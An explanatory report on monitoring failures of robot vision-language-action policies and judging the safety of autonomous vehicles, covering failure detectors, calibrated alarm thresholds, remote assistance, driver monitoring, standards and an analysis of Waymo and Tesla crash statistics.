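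Novelty is a poor signal of failure for general-purpose robots because they often handle unfamiliar rooms and objects successfully. Disagreement between predicted actions is more informative but takes computing time to measure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) drew 32 samples for each comparison method and ran these methods on recordings because they were too slow for a moving robot. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses less computation by comparing consecutive action chunks where they overlap. If each chunk covers one second and the robot replans after half a second, two chunks contain commands for the same half-second. A large difference between the two sets of commands suggests that the plan is unstable.

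An alarm can make the robot slow down, stop, retry or ask a person for help. Slowing down does little harm if the alarm is false. Stopping prevents further movement but leaves the task unfinished, and retrying works only if the object is still within reach.

### SAFE: reading the model's internal features

*SAFE* (2025) presents a monitor that reads the numbers in a VLA's final layer before the model turns them into an action. The paper examines these features in OpenVLA, π0 and its variant π0-FAST as they carry out various tasks. In a two-dimensional plot of π0-FAST's features, failed runs from different tasks fell in the same region, which the paper calls the "failure zone". In one run, the features stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot.

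A small network with one or two layers learns to turn the features into a failure score. It needs only a label for each whole run, success or failure, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong. In one version, the score is a running total:

s_t = Σ σ(g(e_τ)), summed over all steps τ up to t

Here e_τ stands for the features at step τ, g is the small network, and σ maps its output to between 0 and 1. The score never falls, so it accumulates even during a successful run. The threshold therefore has to vary with time.

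The developers kept some tasks out of the training data to test whether the monitor worked on unfamiliar ones. They report AUROC, which here is the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. For example, if two failed runs score 9 and 4 and three successful runs score 5, 3 and 2, the failed run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

Across four simulated combinations of model and benchmark, SAFE's two versions averaged 78.0% and 77.0% on unseen tasks. The best alternative, which compared the features directly with stored examples of success and failure, averaged 73.9%. On familiar tasks, SAFE's advantage over that method was at most one point. Scores based on the probability the model assigned to its actions were close to chance on unseen tasks, at 54% to 62%.

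SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each computation, whereas drawing ten actions instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. But because SAFE reads the policy network's features, it can update only when the network runs. With long action chunks, its alarms have the same delay as the policy's own reactions, so SAFE cannot replace a scanner wired to the brakes.

The labels also limit what SAFE can learn about collisions, because they record only whether the robot completed its task. A deployer who wants collision warnings would instead have to label each training run by whether a collision occurred.

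An AUROC doesn't show whether an alarm comes in time. SAFE's figures use the highest score in the whole run, which may occur after the robot has failed. The developers therefore also compared the timing of the alarms with when a person judged that the robot had failed or needed help. They found that SAFE could detect failures early in a run, potentially before they happened.

### Failure signatures in the motor commands

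A monitor that watches only motor commands needs no access to the model. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested several such monitors in simulation on three small policies. VQ-BeT, which selects movements from a learned set of discrete codes, and Diffusion Policy, which refines random noise into a smooth movement, had to push a block to a target. ACT, which outputs short sequences of actions, had to pass a cube between two arms with 14 joints in total. The table gives each signal's AUROC for predicting that a run would fail.

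| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Smoothness from one step to the next | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Breaches of a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Stalling | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Jerk works well for detecting failures in VQ-BeT because jumps between codes produce rough, oscillating movement when the policy is failing. Diffusion Policy smooths its movements even when they are wrong, so jerk does not help detect its failures. ACT failed in 19 of 50 runs, and Gupta attributes these failures to movements that were physically plausible but did not accomplish the task.

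Speed was a poor predictor of failure throughout. With Diffusion Policy, runs that broke the speed limit more often were slightly more likely to succeed, because successful runs involved larger movements. A speed cap still reduces the energy of an impact, but staying under it is not evidence that the robot is completing its task.

Direction reversals had the highest AUROC for all three policies, which qualifies Gupta's conclusion that no single monitor works for every design. The data better support the narrower claim that a monitor that works on one design can be useless on another, as happened with jerk. Comparisons with ACT are partly uncertain because it had a different task from the other two policies.

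Gupta tested policies with 38 million to 262 million parameters, but not π0 or OpenVLA, which has 7 billion. Each signal was an average or total over the whole run, so the study does not show how early an alarm would have come. No monitor of this type can detect a smooth, confident reach for the wrong object, because the movement is wrong only in relation to the scene and the instruction.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

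Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold from runs that succeeded. Suppose a developer collects 99 successful runs, records the highest score in each and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the 95th score. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps below, between and above the sorted scores. Only five gaps lie above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm during that run is at most 5%.

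In general, for n successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 successful runs, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. SAFE uses a version in which the threshold follows the average score of successful runs over time, plus a margin. *VLA-FAIL* uses a constant threshold because some of its tasks vary greatly in length. It also combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either one fires. If each had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate could reach 10%.

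The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it while detecting almost no failures. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all runs, so a monitor with an overall false alarm rate of 5% might raise false alarms in 1% of runs with mugs and 20% of runs with transparent glasses. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α", which readers could easily misread as meaning that 95% of alarms are real when α is 5%.

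The calculation also assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the probabilities. Afternoon sun, a moved camera or a new task can break this assumption. If the scores of successful runs follow a normal curve and a change in lighting raises all of them by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate goes from 5% to 26%. If a change lowers the scores of failed runs, the monitor misses more failures, and no alarm reveals the problem. SAFE's own tests depart from the assumption, because its developers calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks and applied it to unfamiliar ones.

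In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem by rerunning policies with distracting objects and reworded instructions, then using these runs to train and calibrate a SAFE-type monitor. On a real arm running π0, in tests with new objects, clutter and changed lighting, the monitor's average F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But a rule that raised an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73, because about 58% of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, the method beat that rule by 0.81 to 0.77. The method also requires developers to anticipate the kinds of change the robot will meet.

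A monitor can be good at recognizing when a failure is near and still raise too many alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%. With the rectangle in place, a simple classifier on the model's internal features distinguished steps shortly before a failure from much earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. Shifting the image instead lowered the AUROC to 0.689. With unaltered images, the monitor averaged 3.32 warnings per run.

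The choice of threshold partly explains these warnings. Mahato and Ren set it at the 95th percentile of individual step scores, and a run contains many steps, so its score can cross the threshold several times. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA also failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images. The AUROC of 0.972 is probably too favourable, because the researchers trained and tested the classifier on the same tasks and starting positions.

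### When most alarms are false

Even a much better monitor has difficulty with rare failures. Suppose a robot fails in one run out of 1,000, and its monitor detects 90% of failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of successful runs. The probability that an alarm is real is

0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

In 100,000 runs, the monitor would raise 90 real alarms and 4,995 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, a developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.09% without losing any detections.

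It is generous to assume that a monitor detects 90% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the scores of failed and successful runs follow normal curves of equal width, such a monitor has an AUROC of about 98%. SAFE's average AUROC is 78%. Under the same assumption about scores, a monitor with that AUROC would detect only about 29% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate, and fewer than 0.6% of its alarms would be real.

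Almost all the alarms that operators answer are false. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each carry out 20 tasks an hour would produce about 1,017 alarms an hour, of which 18 would be real. If each alarm took a minute to check, 17 people would have to work without a break, and each would see about one real failure an hour. Someone who dismissed every alarm without checking it would be right 98% of the time. Operators have a strong incentive to check quickly, and a quick check may miss the subtle error that the policy made.

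A second check can remove many false alarms before they reach a person. The robot could slow down at the first alarm while a larger model examines the scene. If that model confirms 90% of real failures and 5% of false alarms, and its errors are independent of the monitor's, 81 real alarms and about 250 false ones remain of the original 5,085. Nearly a quarter of the alarms that reach a person are then real, but 19 failures in 100 go unreported instead of 10. The benefit would be smaller if the two models made the same errors.

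### Whether acting on an alarm helps

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after an alarm. They saved the state of a simulated robot at many points during each run, then returned to those points and tried different responses. The study used OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 and produced 128,340 continuations.

In one group of 66 failed runs by OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 contained a point from which the policy had at least a 50% chance of success if it continued. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also perform a fixed recovery routine, in which it paused, sometimes lowered and released the object, and pulled back before trying again. In the other 32 runs, neither continuing nor the recovery routine gave at least a 50% chance of success at any point the researchers tested. In some other conditions, the routine lowered the chance of success.

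Stopping and starting again has a cost as well. In simplified form, the highest false-alarm rate at which this response still pays is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d·B/K

Whether a monitor lowers the average cost of a run depends on its false alarm rate, the share of runs that fail, the share of failures it detects, the average saving from stopping a failed run early, and the average cost of stopping a run that would have succeeded. In the study's main tests, even a detector that identified every failure immediately would lower the cost only if its false alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%. None of the real monitors lowered the cost compared with never intervening.

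This result depends on how much harm a failure does. In the simulation, failed runs continued until time ran out, so an early stop saved only time. In the earlier example of one failure in 1,000 runs, the formula implies that stopping is worthwhile if it prevents at least 56 times as much harm as a needless stop causes. Preventing a crushed hand would meet that condition, but avoiding a delay in folding towels would not. Deployers should therefore set separate thresholds for ordinary task failures and for events that could injure someone.

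A robot could respond better if its monitor identified the type of failure, but monitors are still poor at this. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a monitor on a real robot identified the type correctly in 54.3% of failures on familiar tasks but only 21.7% on unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give 20%. When a monitor can't distinguish a slipped cup from a blocked arm, the robot should respond in a way that is safe in both cases, which rules out opening the gripper if it might still be holding hot coffee.

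### Remote assistance and its delay

A machine can also ask a person elsewhere for help. In remote assistance, that person looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a route, while the software keeps control of the movement. In remote driving or teleoperation, the person controls the machine directly, as 1X's employees do with the NEO robot.

The delay in remote assistance includes the time the assistant needs to understand the scene as well as the network delay. Suppose the video takes 0.2 s to arrive, the assistant needs 10 s to open it and understand the scene, and the answer takes 0.1 s to return. In those 10.3 s, a car at 50 km/h travels 143 m, and a robot and a person approaching each other at a combined 2.6 m/s get 27 m closer. Remote assistance therefore cannot prevent an imminent collision. The machine has to reach a safe state by itself first, and the assistant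 can then help decide when and how it should continue.

A remote operator who is already driving needs no time to take over, but the network delay remains. With the same connection, the operator reacts 0.3 s later than they would in the car, which adds 4.2 m to the stopping distance at 50 km/h. If the connection fails, the vehicle again has to stop by itself.

Assistants also depend on the machine's cameras. In the Waymo case, where the car stopped for a police officer and then moved off, an assistant who joined after the officer disappeared from view would have seen an intersection that looked clear. Sending the preceding half-minute of video with the request would let the assistant see the officer's signal, but would lengthen the delay.

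Many machines may need help at once. If a power cut switches off a city's traffic lights, hundreds of cars could request help within a few minutes, and a team sized for average demand would have a long queue. Operators should plan for that peak and decide where waiting cars can stop without blocking an ambulance.

### The driver as the last monitor

In a car with driver assistance, the driver is the last monitor. They have to notice the software's errors, often without an alarm, and take over within a second or two. This becomes harder as the software improves. If it needs correction once in 1,000 miles, someone who drives 30 miles a day goes about a month between errors. Researchers call the resulting loss of vigilance automation complacency, according to Digital Trends.

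The Fairfield crash of 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car inside a freeway closure, may be an extreme example. The Tesla drove in at freeway speed while emergency lights were flashing at the scene of an earlier fatal crash, according to Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on*. Two officers in the patrol car were injured, and two others standing behind it ran clear, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. The 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, and they said he was not drunk.

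Apparently no one had publicly confirmed by late November that FSD was active. The highway patrol did not say whether the system had been engaged throughout, and Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026) reports that police had not disclosed whether the car had issued any alerts. If the driver's account is right, the software failed to avoid a marked closure, and the driver monitoring neither got him to take over nor stopped the car in time. If FSD was off, the crash provides little evidence about either safeguard.

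Tesla's main check on the driver is a cabin camera that tracks the face and eyes. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate when something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. Poor light could therefore weaken the check while also making the road harder for the software and the driver to see. The Fairfield crash happened shortly before midnight, but it is not publicly known whether the cabin camera had a usable view of the driver. In July 2026, someone in British Columbia filmed a driver in large sunglasses who was apparently asleep at about 100 km/h.

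Drivers can also be inattentive while awake. In June 2024 a Tesla hit a parked police car at a crash scene in Fullerton, California, and its driver admitted using his phone while the car was in self-driving mode, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024). The officer and a dispatcher got out of the way. Police did not confirm which Tesla system, if any, was active. A US congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping Tesla drivers, but we can't calculate how often this happens without knowing the number of miles driven.

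A stricter driver monitor would treat the driver as inattentive whenever it could not see their eyes. It would warn the driver, then slow the car and stop it in a safe place if the eyes stayed hidden. Attentive people in sunglasses would get many false alarms, and some would look for ways to defeat the camera. An infrared camera that can see through many sunglasses would reduce these false alarms, but it would not detect an inattentive driver whose eyes are open.

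## Deciding whether a system is safe enough to release

Fences, filters, monitors and supervising drivers all let some failures through, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to use the machine around people. Developers of driverless cars increasingly set out their reasons in a safety case, a document that supports a claim about safety with evidence and an explicit argument.

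For a car that drives past parked vans, the claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk to someone who steps out from between them. The argument would be that the car slows down until it can stop within the distance it can see. The evidence could include braking tests on dry and wet roads, measured reaction times, and logs of how fast the car passes parked vehicles.

An assessor looks for facts that would undermine the argument that a system is safe. After the Santa Monica collision, records showing that the car detected the girl quickly would not support that argument, because it depends on how fast the car drove while she was hidden. A safety case can therefore fail even if all its test results are correct.

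### What the standards require

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Document | What it covers | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Vehicles and other products that work without human supervision | A safety case with independent assessment | Published in 2020, third edition 2023, voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | An argument, with evidence, that the component is safe in its role | Published in December 2024, provisional |
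| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risk assessment and reliable protective functions | New editions published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively, including humanoids | Not settled | Unpublished draft |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU, including robots | Risk assessment, with outside assessment of some learned safety functions | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
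| UN Regulation No. 185 and a matching global technical regulation | Driverless vehicles | A safety case, audited management and monitoring in service | Adopted in June 2026 |

UL 4600 lists topics that a developer must address in the safety case or justify leaving out. It sets no maximum crash rate and contains no driving test. ISO/PAS 8800, which supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, applies similar reasoning to learned components. For example, the developer of a pedestrian detector must define what it has to detect, show that the training and test data cover those cases, and plan how to notice after release if the data no longer match the road.

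Under ISO 10218, an engineer can argue that a robot arm is safe while saying almost nothing about its learned policy. If a certified scanner and safety controller stop the arm before it reaches anyone, safety depends on the scanner, the controller and the brakes, whatever the policy does. This argument doesn't work for a humanoid that can't stop without its balance software. ISO 25785-1 should eventually cover such robots, but until ISO publishes it, the maker of an industrial humanoid has no finished standard written for it.

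The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether that wording covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. Even if it does, a VLA that only decides how to fetch the mug may fall outside the requirement if a conventional scanner performs the safety function.

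### Approval rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also monitor its performance after release and equip the vehicle to record safety data.

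The draft rules give no number for "unreasonable risk". *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". According to the analysis, the draft sets no quantitative performance thresholds, so the manufacturer has to state in its safety case how much risk is acceptable and justify that choice. The manufacturer also has to describe the system's operating domain.

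Sources disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to take effect within about a month, but a UN official quoted in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP story in The Korea Herald, gave January 2027. The dates may differ because the forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. Members of a 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals and have six months to object to a new regulation, which fits the January date. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, under which countries do not recognise each other's approvals.

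The UN vote does not change American law. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, many of which assume a human driver. NHTSA has proposed changes to six of these standards, and its head said at a recent workshop that final rules were close, according to the Chinese news report *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (凤凰网, 3 December 2026). The existing rules apply until the final ones take effect. In September NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or exterior mirrors, without first seeking an exemption.

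In a project called ASCEND, NHTSA is developing its first standard for how well automated systems drive, which dropping the pedal requirement does not address. The agency has run pilot tests of intersection scenarios with several companies it has not named. The tests use movable vehicles and dummy pedestrians to create realistic traffic.

Congress may require companies to prepare safety cases. A House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act on 10 February (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). The bill would require a company to prepare a safety case for each version of its system before selling it, and would give the government until 30 September 2027 to issue the detailed rule (PolicyRisk, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*). An earlier draft would have let manufacturers certify their own safety cases (Smart Cities Dive). In May, a House committee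 approved another bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, by 62 votes to 2 (Holland & Knight, 2026). Its safety-case requirement covers heavy trucks and other large commercial vehicles but not most robotaxis (Sidley, *The BUILD America 250 Act*).

### The rule of three

A safety case for a road vehicle usually needs evidence about very rare events. Suppose that a car causes deaths at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability that it covers n miles without a death is

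(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

If the true rate is λ per mile, the chance of a clean record over n miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. If the rate were above 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, a result they call the rule of three.

To rule out a rate of one death per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death. Ruling out the average rate for all American driving, roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, takes about 250 million. If one death occurs, the upper limit on the death rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and the company needs about 470 million miles to rule out the rate of one in 100 million.

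Less severe outcomes happen more often, so estimating their rate takes fewer miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, according to the company. A fleet could rule out a rate that high after 14 million miles without such a crash. Tesla had claimed nearly 2 million unsupervised robotaxi miles by October. Even with no such crashes, that distance could not rule out a rate of 1.5 per million miles, seven times the human rate.

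The rule also applies to hours of robot work. Figure's earlier humanoid worked for about 1,250 hours at BMW, with extra safety barriers. If it hurt nobody in that time, its injury rate there was probably below one injury per 417 hours, which is far too weak a limit for a machine meant to work every day.

### What a software change does to the evidence

The miles in these calculations count only if the system being released drove them. When a developer retrains a network, its behaviour can change in scenes unrelated to the reason for retraining. Retraining a car to recognise floodwater better might make it worse at recognising children beside buses. Correcting a speed limit in ordinary code has a more predictable effect, so an engineer can more easily argue that the old evidence still holds.

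Waymo's fleet covers about 4 million miles a week, so the company would have to leave its software unchanged for 75 weeks to gather 300 million miles on one version. If a new version drove 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which would take less than four weeks, that would be enough to show that it has fewer such crashes than human drivers. Showing that it is as safe as the old version would take about 270 million miles without a serious-injury crash, because Waymo's published record amounts to only about 0.011 such crashes per million miles.

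Waymo combines all its software releases in its crash statistics because smaller groups would give less certain results. It says that it checks each new release against set criteria before deployment, then uses the crash record to check whether that approval process works. This approach is reasonable, but outsiders can check only the crash record. Miles driven by older versions are evidence about the company's process, but only indirect evidence about the current version.

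### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's current safety page reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, based on 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. Waymo previously reported 92% fewer, based on more than 170 million miles.

The percentage is based on very few crashes. The page gives a reduction of 94.82%, or 55 crashes, which implies about 58 expected for human drivers and three for Waymo. The city figures also total three, with two in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. Allowing only for chance, a count of three has a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Three more such crashes would have lowered the published figure to 90%. If Waymo cannot obtain the police report in time, it marks the crash's status "unknown" and leaves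 it out of this category.

A crash counts, regardless of fault, if the police report records that anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car, died or had an "incapacitating" injury. The comparison group is all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes for both Waymo and human drivers. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the common mistake of comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would nearly double Waymo's apparent relative rate.

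Waymo raises the human crash rate for all injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, so the 95% reduction in those does not depend on the estimate of unreported crashes.

The human group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. The result shows that Waymo does better than current driving as a whole, but it doesn't establish whether Waymo does better than an attentive person in a new car. In an earlier study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo has not found mileage data that would let it compare itself with sober drivers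 or adjust for the time of day.

Waymo cars often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure, but this is unlikely to explain most of the benefit. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also down by 82%, and that count does not depend on whether the Waymo car carries passengers.

Waymo's researchers published the methods in peer-reviewed papers, including one in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covers 56.7 million miles. That study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The 95% figure comes from a later update of Waymo's own page and has not been peer-reviewed, although Waymo publishes the crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation. There were so few serious crashes that the rise from 85% to 95% does not prove that newer software is safer.

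Waymo's record is strong evidence of fewer injuries on surface streets in five metropolitan areas. It does not establish the rate of deaths, which Waymo does not report separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record does not show how safe the vehicles are in snow.

### Tesla's comparison with human drivers

Tesla claims in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* that cars using FSD have seven times fewer major collisions. The claim comes from the November 2025 figures in Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Teslas using FSD in North America had one major collision per 5.11 million miles, compared with Tesla's estimate of one per 698,781 miles for all US vehicles, a ratio of 7.3.

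EV Insider (2026) relays figures from early 2026 that allow a closer comparison. Teslas using FSD went 5.30 million miles per major collision, 2.4 times as far as the 2.18 million for Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. People driving Teslas without FSD already go about three times as far between major collisions as Tesla's "U.S. average", so most of the claimed advantage over that average does not come from FSD.

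Part of that factor of three comes from the age of the vehicles. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features found in new cars. Tesla also counts a major collision mainly when an airbag or similar device deploys, whereas the government sample behind the US average includes crashes in which a vehicle needed towing but no airbag went off. Tesla calls the comparison with its manually driven cars "the most direct and statistically valid".

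Even the ratio of 2.4 depends on where people use the system. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators, breaks down the North American rates by type of road. On main urban roads (arterials), the rate of major collisions with FSD was 69% lower than for manual driving with active safety, but it was only 40% lower on local streets, where pedestrians are often close to traffic. The ratio on local streets is therefore about 1.7.

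European figures in EVwire show how a combined ratio can exaggerate the benefit.

| | FSD: collisions | FSD: million km | Manual: collisions | Manual: million km | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 3 | 65.5 | 137 | 578.1 | 5.2 |
| Other roads | 9 | 36.6 | 490 | 717.6 | 2.8 |
| All roads | 12 | 102.1 | 627 | 1,295.7 | 4.1 |

Highways made up 64% of the distance driven with FSD but only 45% of the manual distance, and collisions are rarer on highways in both groups. If the manual drivers had driven FSD's mix of roads at their own collision rate for each type of road, they would have had about 40 collisions over the same 102.1 million km, against FSD's 12. This adjustment lowers the ratio of the manual collision rate to FSD's from 4.1 to 3.4. The highway ratio is also sensitive to chance, since three more FSD collisions on highways would have halved it.

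Tesla acknowledges in the dossier that it does not adjust these fleet comparisons for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. When conditions become difficult, drivers may switch FSD off or the system may hand over, and the harder miles then count as manual driving. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active within five seconds beforehand, but Koopman notes that federal crash reporting uses 30 seconds. Tesla would therefore not count a crash against FSD if the system steered into a dangerous position and the driver took control six seconds before the crash. Koopman concludes that FSD could be safer or more dangerous than manual driving under the same conditions. Tesla's later breakdown by road type addresses part of his criticism, but the other gaps in the comparisons remain.

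The figures also describe the software and a supervising driver together. Suppose that drivers prevent nine out of ten major collisions that the software would otherwise cause. Without the drivers, one collision per 5.3 million miles would become one per 530,000, about four times the rate of manually driven Teslas. Until someone measures the share that drivers actually prevent, nobody can use the supervised record to approve driverless operation.

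Tesla's dossier also reports more than 793,000 test miles in eight European countries without a collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". At the North American collision rate for Teslas driven manually with active safety, a driver would have about a 70% chance of covering that distance without a major collision. The record is therefore weak evidence that FSD is safer than manual driving with active safety.

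### Good averages and repeated failures

Waymo recalled its cars for moving off too early beside school buses, driving into floodwater and ignoring a police officer's order, while its published injury rates stayed far below those of human drivers. Both can be true because an average gives each situation only as much weight as its share of the miles:

R = Σ wᵢ·rᵢ

If we assume for simplicity that human drivers crash equally often in every situation, a car's overall crash rate relative to theirs is R = Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of miles in situation i and rᵢ is the relative crash rate there. Suppose a car has 95% fewer crashes than a human in 999 miles out of 1,000 but ten times as many in the remaining one. Then R = 0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.06, so the reported reduction falls only from 95% to 94%.

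The average can also leave out a failure. If a robotaxi drives past a school bus while children are getting off and hits nobody, its crash rate stays the same. The April flood did not add to the injury rate either.

A flaw in shared software can recur in every car in the fleet and may endanger the same group each time, such as children at bus stops. A lower rate of injuries among drivers elsewhere does not make that risk acceptable. Koopman adds that American regulators can require a recall for a specific dangerous behaviour even if a vehicle's overall crash rate is acceptable. A sound safety case therefore contains a separate claim for each serious hazard as well as one about average safety.

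Waymo's crash types show smaller differences of the same sort. It had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers. But it had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of 48%. These counts don't show which vehicle was behind, so a developer would have to examine the rear-end crashes separately to learn whether its cars brake in ways that other drivers don't expect.

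### What simulation can replace

Simulation can supply many encounters with situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road. Its role is easiest to see if the collision rate is broken down by scenario:

λ = Σ fᵢ·qᵢ

where fᵢ is how often scenario i occurs per mile and qᵢ is the probability that it ends in a collision. A simulator can estimate qᵢ. Suppose that someone steps out from between parked cars once in 50,000 miles. By the rule of three, a developer needs 3,000 encounters without a collision to show that qᵢ is below one in 1,000. That would take 150 million miles on the road, but a simulator can run 3,000 encounters without endangering anyone and repeat them for every new software version.

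We have to get fᵢ from observing real traffic, not from the simulator. Simulation also gives no evidence about scenarios that nobody thought to include, so a billion simulated miles without a death cannot be treated as real miles in the rule of three. The 3,000 runs count as 3,000 separate tests only if they vary as real encounters do. If every simulated child wears a bright jacket and crosses at a steady pace, most of the runs repeat the same test.

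Perception is particularly hard to simulate because a network may respond differently to artificial glare than to real glare. Developers can test the network on sensor data recorded during real drives. The images are realistic, but the recorded road users don't react if the new software brakes earlier than the old software did. Other developers generate the scene step by step as the test runs, which lets road users react but relies on artificial images and a model of human behaviour. Either method can miss an error that the other would catch.

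Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known human mistakes, but it cannot show how often the software would cause a crash that no human driver would have, because the sample contains only crashes that humans had.

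Under the UN rules, a manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible. One way is to use the simulator to predict the result of a track test before running it. If the simulator predicts that the car will stop two metres short of a dummy but the car hits the dummy, the manufacturer has to correct the simulator before relying on its other results. A single simulator setting can greatly affect the results, as the navigation tests described earlier show.

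### Releasing in stages

A developer can limit the harm from an unknown flaw by releasing the system to a small operating domain first. The rule of three indicates how fast it can then expand. If a fleet has driven n₁ miles without an injury and will drive n₂ miles in the next stage, its record still allows for an expected

3·n₂/n₁

injuries in that stage. Doubling the distance leaves up to six injuries plausible, and increasing it tenfold leaves up to 30. These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. A developer that wants to expand faster needs other evidence, such as counts of near-contacts and hard braking, which build up sooner than injuries do.

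The calculation also assumes that the next stage resembles the last, so it is best to change one condition at a time:

- Speed: going from 25 to 45 mph more than triples the braking distance, and the car needs to recognise hazards from farther away.
- Place: a new city may have different signals, school-bus rules and road layouts. The human crash rate changes as well, so the developer needs a new baseline.
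- Weather: the car has to notice when rain or fog takes it outside its approved conditions, then reach a safe state. A company that approves its cars for clear weather still has to test them at the start of a storm.

A robot can be released in similar stages. It first works behind a fence with a low speed cap, then near trained workers, and only later near people who do not know how it moves. Each step removes a protection or adds people who behave less predictably. The safety case for the fenced robot may rest on a switch that stops it when the gate opens, and that argument no longer applies once the fence is gone.

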